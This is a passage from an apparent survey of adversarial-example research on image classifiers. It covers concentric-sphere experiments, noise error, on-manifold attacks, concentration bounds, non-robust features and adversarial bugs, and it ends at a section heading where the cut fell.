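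The number of heads in n coin tosses varies by chance in proportion to √n, so the share of coins that must be turned over to get from a typical outcome to a rare set of outcomes shrinks like 1/√n. If the rare set consists of the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, a typical input needs only a small change to become an error.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with a known manifold. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and each sphere is one class, so a point's distance from the origin gives its true label.

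They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere, rescaling each point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on the sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors, at a mean L2 distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

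Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier of these data. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier mislabels and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality: of all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, the one farthest on average from the other points is a cap, meaning the part of the sphere above a certain height.

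If the error rate μ is 0.001 and the dimension n is 500, the height of a random point is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap covering 0.1% of the sphere starts 3.09 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.14. Most points have heights near 0, so a typical point is about 0.14 from an error, although two random points are about 1.41 apart. For the typical distance to an error to double to 0.28, the error rate would have to fall to about 3 in 10 billion.

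Across 60 networks with three designs and five amounts of training data, the measured distances were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to estimate. On the spheres, making a network much more robust therefore requires making it more accurate. Detecting adversarial examples wouldn't help much, because most errors, whether or not an attacker produced them, have a correctly labelled point nearby.

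One of the three designs is simple enough to show where the errors come from. It squares its hidden units' weighted sums, and after a rotation of the axes, it labels a point "outer" if

α₁x₁² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² > 1

The network classifies every point correctly only if every α is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. Suppose instead that half of them are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so all 500 are outside that range. A random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the coordinates, so the high and low values average out. The sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network mislabels fewer than one random point in a trillion. But an inner point that lies exactly along an axis with α = 1.2 has a sum of 1.2, so the network labels it "outer".

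After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 values were outside the permitted range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. With 50 million points, all 500 values were within the range and no adversarial examples remained. Errors on the spheres are therefore avoidable, but removing them barely lowers the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss and brought adversarial examples back after 1,000 steps.

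### From errors in noise to adversarial distance

There is no formula for the true label of a photograph, but adding noise to a photograph gives a distribution with known geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares a network's error rate on noisy copies of an image with the distance from the clean image to the nearest image the network misclassifies.

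For a linear classifier, either quantity determines the other. Let the noise have standard deviation σ per pixel value, and let d be the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Only the noise's component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also σ, however many pixels there are. The classifier makes an error when this component exceeds d, so an error rate of μ implies

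d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, from the original, so a 1% error rate among noisy copies implies an error about 24 times closer to the original.

Networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images were close to the line the formula predicts. The network that deviated most had been adversarially trained, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

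The formula can fit poorly for a single image. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a panda photograph, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. But PGD also found an image that the network labelled "indri" at a distance of only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a limit for all classifiers here too. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). This limit does not apply to the clean image, since a classifier could be right everywhere near it and wrong farther out, where the noisy copies lie. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception of this sort, since it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate in noise.

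These measurements count against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets, because random noise would almost never land in one. They fit well with the idea that the model's response is nearly linear. They don't show errors inside the training distribution, though, because a noisy photograph is off the manifold of clean ones.

### On-manifold adversarial examples in images

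An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that stays on the data manifold and keeps its true class, but that the classifier mislabels. To search for such images, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, needed a manifold. They made one dataset, FONTS, with a program that draws a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces and then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. Varying these four transformations moves an image along a manifold that is known exactly.

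For real images, they trained a separate generative model on each class. Its encoder turns an image x into ten latent numbers z, and its decoder, dec, turns such numbers back into an image. The attack then searches for a change ζ to the latent numbers that solves

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

where f is the classifier and y the correct label. Because the decoder learned from images of one class only, its output should still belong to that class.

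The resulting changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary PGD produced noise-like patterns. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbation led almost straight off the manifold. Random noise would give a similar result, as it would in Shamir and colleagues' measurements.

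Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked them in both ways. With more training images, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model was less accurate.

Robustness to on-manifold adversarial examples is essentially generalisation, because the training distribution could have produced these images. Mislabelling one is a test error, which the attack finds by searching instead of by random sampling. Training on such examples therefore reduced test error, especially when there were few training images.

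The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed as test error fell. This counts against extending the result for spheres to images, because lower test error should then have pushed adversarial examples farther away. A success rate near 100% could hide a small improvement, but the average perturbation size on CelebA, a set of face photographs, led to the same conclusion.

### Impossibility theorems

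Several theorems extend the argument from spheres to broader families of distributions and conclude that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator makes each image from d independent, normally distributed latent numbers. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then at least a share

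1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

of them are within a distance η of another generated image with a different label. For η = 2L, this is 83%.

Whether 2L is a small distance depends on d. If L is 1 and a typical image has length √d, the perturbation is 2% of the image's length for d = 10,000 but 45% for d = 20, which is about the dimension Salvatore and colleagues estimate for a natural image class. The theorem also covers a perfect classifier, whose label changes only where the true class does, so under these assumptions the classes themselves are close together.

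Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of the generated images, at least 81% of the images have a perturbation no longer than 2L that changes both classifiers' labels. This form of transfer would explain why some adversarial examples work on separately trained networks, which leftover random weights can't explain. But it doesn't explain why the networks often give the same wrong label.

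Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make no assumption about a generator, only that each class has a bounded density. With pixel values between 0 and 1, all possible images form a cube. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to a uniform spread over the cube. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, then at least a share

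1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of the class's images are either mislabelled or within an L2 distance ε of an adversarial example. For a uniform class, U is 1, and the share is 99.97% at ε = 1, although the cube of CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of about 55.

Real classes are far from uniform, and U can be enormous. If a class used only half the brightness range at each of the 3,072 positions, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee for ε below about 18. In the L-infinity norm, the same formula gives no guarantee at ε = 8/255 even for a uniform class. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the data distribution, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

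### Concentration in real data

A theorem by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody gives a lower bound on a classifier's error rate under attack, for any data distribution. An attacker who can move inputs by up to a distance ε can cause an error on any input within ε of one the classifier already gets wrong. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is μ, its error rate under attack is therefore at least the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share μ of them. This minimum depends on how concentrated the data are, which has to be measured separately.

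Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated concentration of measure for image datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. For the L-infinity norm, they covered dense clusters of training images with high-dimensional boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error set, and counted the test images in that set or within the perturbation budget of it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network mislabelled 12.7% of clean images and 52.96% under attack at 8/255. An error set of 14.22% found by this method grew to only 29.21% when expanded by the same budget. The figures were much closer on MNIST, at 10.7% for the network under attack and 8.28% for the expanded set.

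These figures are only upper bounds on the effect of concentration, since a better search may find a set that grows less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found sets that grow much less. They looked for a direction along which the images vary a lot, placed a flat boundary so that a small share of images was on the wrong side, and counted how many more a perturbation could push across. On normally distributed data, where the correct answer was 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%.

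| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Growth of error set, Mahloujifar and colleagues | Growth of error set, Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% to 17.46% | 5.24% to 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% |

Concentration alone therefore doesn't prevent a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 5% error from having a robust accuracy above 93%. The most robust network in Bunzel's list has a similar clean error, 6.4%, but its robust accuracy is 75.3%.

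Unlike the spheres, images vary much more along some directions than others. Gilmer and colleagues had already placed a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variance in MNIST, so that 1% of the images fell beyond it and counted as errors. The average L2 distance to this error set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of a convolutional network that mislabelled 0.7% of the images.

However, the estimates don't use the labels. An error set defined as the far side of a flat boundary contains whichever images fall there, whatever their labels, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with such errors may not be learnable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) treats the labels as essential to finding the limits of robustness. The achievable robust accuracy could therefore be well below 93%, but concentration would not be the reason.

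Natural images may also violate the theorems' assumptions. According to *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), the smooth-generator theorem assumes that examples of different classes are close in the latent space, which rules out a manifold with separate pieces. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that the natural images of a class may be a tiny part of the region where the network gives that label. If those images all lie deep inside the region, a theorem about its volume can't explain why they have adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples aren't inevitable if each class is sufficiently localised.

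Human vision is further evidence against the assumptions. A theorem about every classifier applies to people too, yet the perturbations that fool networks generally don't fool people. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if people are robust, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that the bound for spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

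### Consequences for the off-manifold account

The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples require unconstrained directions. The training points vary along every axis, and at each point of a sphere in 500 dimensions, 499 directions are tangent and only one is normal. The errors are on the manifold, so a defence that moved inputs back there would not correct them, even if the manifold's location were known exactly.

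Fawzi and colleagues showed that a classifier based on perfect knowledge of the manifold can be at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as to on-manifold ones. Suppose the classifier gives each input the label of the closest point on the manifold, and a perturbation of length r changes the label of an image x. Because x is on the manifold, the manifold point closest to the perturbed image is at most r away from that image. This point is therefore within 2r of x and has a different label, so an on-manifold perturbation of length at most 2r also changes the label.

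Kindermans and Staats compared pixel attacks with on-manifold attacks and found that networks trained on images are much weaker off the manifold than this. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, additional training images hardly affected ordinary attacks, so lower test error alone is unlikely to remove adversarial examples for image classifiers.

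## Predictive features that people do not see

A network's accuracy may depend partly on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, lowering its test error would not make it robust. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that standard image datasets contain many such patterns, which people can't see. The patterns predict the label on new images, so a network trained only for accuracy uses them, and an attacker who changes them also changes the network's prediction.

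### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues gave their definitions for two classes, with y = +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E stands for the average over the distribution. A useful feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

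E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is clearly useful on unaltered inputs but fails the second condition even for γ = 0. The attacker can therefore reverse its correlation with the label.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which the most accurate classifiers depend on non-robust features. Each input has a label y, which is either 1 or −1, and one strong feature, which equals y for 95% of inputs and −y for the rest. It also has 10,000 weak features, each an independent normal variable with mean 0.03y and variance 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

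If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the average of the weak features has mean −0.03y and gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature.

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
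| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |

As in Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear account, the natural signal here grows with the number of features, just as the attacker's shift does. But the noise largely cancels, so a signal only 3% as large as the noise in each feature is enough for near-perfect accuracy. The attacker has to overcome only the signal.

### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

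Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this problem can be both highly accurate and robust. A classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ at a budget of 0.06. For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The 19% comes from the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% accuracy mislabels at most 1% of all inputs, so it mislabels at most a fifth of these. To label the other four fifths correctly, it must rely on the weak features over the strong one. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and shift its weak features to match the other class. The result looks just like a natural input of the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier gives at most a fifth of these altered inputs their original label. Inputs whose strong feature is right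 make up 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The trade-off follows from the distribution itself, so more data would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label. Training on only the better-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier without adversarial training, and adding more pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

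The trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't necessarily hold for every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The fact that a small perturbation can change a network's label doesn't settle whether photographs contain features like these. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on random labels, so it learned nothing that predicts the class of a new image. Its accuracy was 9.8%, about chance. Yet perturbations within 8/255 could make it give any test image its correct label, which for this network was as arbitrary as any other.

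Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested whether the perturbations themselves contain information about the classes. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a perturbation, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, that made the network assign that class. They then replaced the image's label with the target, so a photograph that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network from scratch on only these perturbed, relabelled images, then tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

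"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two versions of the dataset. The first used a random target class for each image, and the second used a fixed target for each original class, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every bird "cat". The paper also repeats the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
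|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is better than it looks, because a network that relied on visible shapes would call a cat in the test set a "deer" and score close to 0%. The new network can do better only by learning the patterns that the perturbations added. Its training images labelled "cat" were images of birds, altered to include patterns that the first network used to identify cats. If real cats show the same patterns, the new network will recognise them.

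The example with 10,000 weak features works the same way. Suppose we replace every label y with −y and shift each weak feature by 0.06 towards the new label. Each weak feature then has mean 0.03 times the new label, just as it originally had mean 0.03 times the true label. The strong feature agrees with the new label only 5% of the time. The best classifier for these data relies mainly on the weak features and treats the strong one as evidence for the opposite label, yet it still classifies 99.4% of unaltered inputs correctly.

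Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment also implies an attack on training data. An attacker who imperceptibly alters every training image, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the resulting network assign 43.7% of test images to a wrong class of the attacker's choice.

### Visible features in the perturbations

A perturbation might also contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. If the images are relabeled at random, the new labels have no correlation with this feature. Perturbing each image towards its new label raises the correlation to 0.1, and a network could learn from that. If every cat is instead relabeled as a dog and every dog as a cat, the perturbations only change the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still predicts the opposite of the new label.

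*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten linear features that Goh could prove were robust. A linear classifier restricted to these features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the images with random targets, and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on those with fixed targets. The total accuracy for random targets on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%; the 88% that Goh used for comparison is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. More complex features could leak more. Visible features therefore explain a substantial part of the result for random targets, so the results for fixed targets are better evidence.

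*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) claims that perturbations contain features people can recognise, which would partly explain why networks learn from relabelled images. With fixed targets, however, these features would have to compete with the full-strength features of the original image, which point to the wrong class.

### Why perturbations are enough to learn from

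In another comment on the experiment, Eric Wallace suggested that the second network simply copies the first, a process known as distillation. A linear classifier shows how this could work. Let the first classifier have weights w of length 1, and let each target t be +1 or −1 at random. The best L2 perturbation towards t is εtw, so the second classifier trains on inputs x + εtw with label t. A simple learning rule averages label times input:

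t(x + εtw) = tx + εw

because t² = 1. Over many examples, tx averages to zero, since t is random, and εw remains. The second classifier ends up with the first one's weights, however small ε is.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the second network copies features from the first, but argued that this supports their hypothesis, because copied features work on new images only if the original features do. If the perturbations contained only patterns with no value on new images, a network that learned those patterns would do badly on such images. They also noted that the experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights.

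In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal inputs. They proved that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for such a network to generalise from them. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary examples, except in specific regions.

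Vardi and colleagues' theorem makes this less surprising. The harmful perturbation in the theorem is a signed sum of all the training inputs, so it can contain information about the whole training set. A later proof for wide two-layer networks drops the assumption of orthogonal inputs and covers any data distribution.

### A flaw in the definition

The definition of a non-robust feature also includes features that don't fit the idea behind it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for non-robust features in the linear task of distinguishing trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. No single principal direction of the data was both useful and non-robust. Goh could make such a feature by adding many directions of low robustness, each with the sign of its correlation with the label, which is similar to averaging 10,000 weak features.

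However, he could also make a non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Take the strong feature x₁ from the earlier example and a pixel u that is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 0.001. After scaling, the feature x₁ + 100u has a usefulness of 0.90, but changing u by 0.06 moves it by about 6. It is non-robust by the definition, although all its predictive power comes from x₁. The large weight on u resembles the leftover weights in directions that the training data never constrain. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

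Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows these mixtures but replied that the experiment with fixed targets rules them out as an explanation of its result. If networks used only such mixtures, the perturbations would reverse the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label, so the second network would fail on the test set. The experiment therefore tests for a stricter property than the one defined, and nobody in the exchange gave a definition of that property.

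### Transfer through shared features

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the similar linear weights that networks learn from the same data. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation allows the shared features to be nonlinear. Because these features are properties of the data distribution, networks trained on separate samples are likely to learn many of the same ones, so changing them fools several networks at once.

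This predicts that an architecture that learns easily from one network's perturbations will also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction with perturbations made for a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. They trained five architectures on the perturbed images, which were relabelled with fixed target classes. The architectures that scored higher on the original test set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. Five architectures are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways that affect both measures.

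### Distance in the data and distance in pixels

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem in which they could calculate the effect of an attack exactly. Each class follows a normal distribution. The means are μ and −μ, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

sign( x · Σ⁻¹μ )

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's budget limits ordinary L2 distance.

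Suppose two classes differ along two independent directions. In the first, the class means are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, the means are 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The second direction separates the classes better, because each mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. The best classifier gives the two directions weights of 1 and 40. It's right 98.7% of the time, but an input at a class mean is only 0.125 from the decision boundary. A classifier that ignores the second direction is right 84.1% of the time, and the same input is at a distance of 1 from its boundary.

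For an attacker who pays a penalty for large perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues calculated how much the attack raises the loss. Each direction i, with variance σᵢ², contributes

( Cσᵢ² / (Cσᵢ² − 1) )² − 1

where C is the weight of the penalty and every Cσᵢ² is greater than 1. With C = 2, two directions of variance 1 contribute 3 each, or 6 in total. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, the total rises to 36.4, nearly all of it from the narrower direction. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when all directions have the same variance, so that the classifier and the attacker measure distance in the same way.

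Training on worst-case perturbations leaves the estimated means unchanged but replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + s + √(sσ² + σ⁴/4)

where s grows with the budget. For s = 0.1, the weights in the two-direction example change from 1 and 40 to 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86.4%, and the distance from a class mean to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77. Real images don't follow two normal distributions, so the theorem illustrates how non-robust features can arise and doesn't measure how common they are in photographs.

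### The distribution and the intended concept

A network that has learned its training distribution correctly can still give a label that people consider wrong if an attack exploits a non-robust feature. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, an attacker can shift each weak feature of a typical class +1 input by 0.06 towards the other class. The strong feature favours +1 at odds of 19 to 1, but the weak features together now favour −1 at odds of about 66 million to 1. The combined odds are about 3.5 million to 1 for −1. The ideal classifier would compute these odds, as would someone who knew the training distribution perfectly but nothing about the attack.

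In this explanation, the gap is between the training distribution and the concept people had in mind. In the earlier ones, unconstrained directions and residual errors leave a gap between the classifier and the best rule for the data. People who label a photograph "cat" mean the animal they can see, but the dataset also contains every other pattern that tends to accompany cats, and training for accuracy treats all of these as evidence. In a larger sample from the same distribution, the patterns people can't see would still predict the label, as would the visible ones.

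Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability depends partly on people, because people decide which changes to an input shouldn't affect its classification. Robustness therefore requires information that the labels don't contain, and a perturbation budget supplies some of it. They also concluded that an explanation of a network limited to features people recognise would leave out part of what the network uses.

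### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples do not depend on predictive features. Nakkiran made such examples by changing PGD so that each step moves the image towards the target class for the network under attack and, at the same time, towards the correct class for ten other networks trained from different random starts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. They transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

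He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on his examples scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned the visible shapes and called cats "deer". With ordinary PGD, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%, so visible shapes still had the larger influence, although in a run with L2 perturbations the network scored higher on the true labels (33.2%) than on the shifted ones (27.3%). How much a network learns from non-robust features depends on the attack that produced the images.

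Nakkiran also built a dataset without any fragile direction. Its images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixel values are about −1 or 1, so a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. This is the kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin found with linear classifiers.

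Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from predictive features. They argued that fixing bugs would not remove the ones that do. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account of transfer, because a new network trained on the examples that didn't transfer learned almost nothing from them.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that doesn't use predictive features. To measure how often ordinary attacks produce these bugs, the researchers trained four more networks with the same design as the attacked network but different random starts. For each successful adversarial example, they averaged the four networks' output probabilities on the original image and, separately, on the perturbed one. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon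 distance between the two averages, which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. If the average probability of "cat" falls from 95% to 90% and "dog" gains the difference, the distance is 0.08.

The final score is this distance divided by its average for pairs of natural images from the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that, for the other networks, the original and perturbed images differ as much as, for example, a typical cat and a typical dog. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely affects the other networks, which points to a bug in the network under attack.

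Crawford and colleagues checked the score against Nakkiran's test. Networks trained on relabelled images from ordinary PGD reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When the perturbations were designed not to fool the other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or change of colour, 85.7% of these non-transferable examples went back to their original label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label.

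The table lists the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10, for ordinary training and for two other kinds of training:

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
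| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, though the network still classified 66.5% of images correctly at that budget. Almost none of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs. Bugs seem to need smaller perturbations than changes to predictive features do. Bugs still exist at 8/255, since Nakkiran's method finds them there for nearly every image, but ordinary PGD changes predictive features when the budget is large enough.

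The other four networks have the same design, training method and training images as the network under attack, so a quirk shared by all five would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that the score may not work when repeated training runs produce very different networks.

### Protection against bugs alone

Bugs tend to lie in sharp dips of the loss, where a small random change to the image can restore the correct label. Crawford and colleagues therefore tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. Other researchers had suggested that this method makes networks robust by teaching them more robust features.

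The method raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, but it did not help at 5/255 or 8/255. The share of bugs among successful attacks fell sharply at the small budgets. The features themselves did not become more robust. Changing them took an average L-infinity perturbation of 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without the method, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) for an adversarially trained network.

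The pattern was even clearer on SVHN's house numbers. At 3/255, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy under attack rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. The perturbation needed to change the features stayed about the same, at 0.021 without sharpness-aware minimisation and 0.019 with it. The method therefore protects only against bugs, so the two weaknesses need different remedies even though they look alike to an attacker.

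### Features outside supervised training

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets by matching a network's internal representation. They started with an adversarially trained network and a training image x. They took a second, randomly chosen image and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of x. They gave the resulting image x's label. Features that the network doesn't use should be unrelated to this label, because they come from the random starting image. They called a collection of such images a robust dataset. The same procedure with an ordinary network gives a non-robust dataset, whose images still look like the random starting images.

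Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used these datasets in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* to test whether non-robust features are useful beyond supervised training, in which a network learns from labels. They added three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on natural images.

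For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' original experiments with supervised training give much closer ratios, 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training images that can still predict a label.

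These results are compatible with the claim that the features predict labels on natural images. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label, and a method that learns without labels is likely to represent that content rather than a faint perturbation. We should therefore expect a low score even if the perturbation is highly predictive. The results do limit the explanation of transfer, because networks that share data must also have a training objective that leads them to use the same features.

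### Why robust datasets fall short

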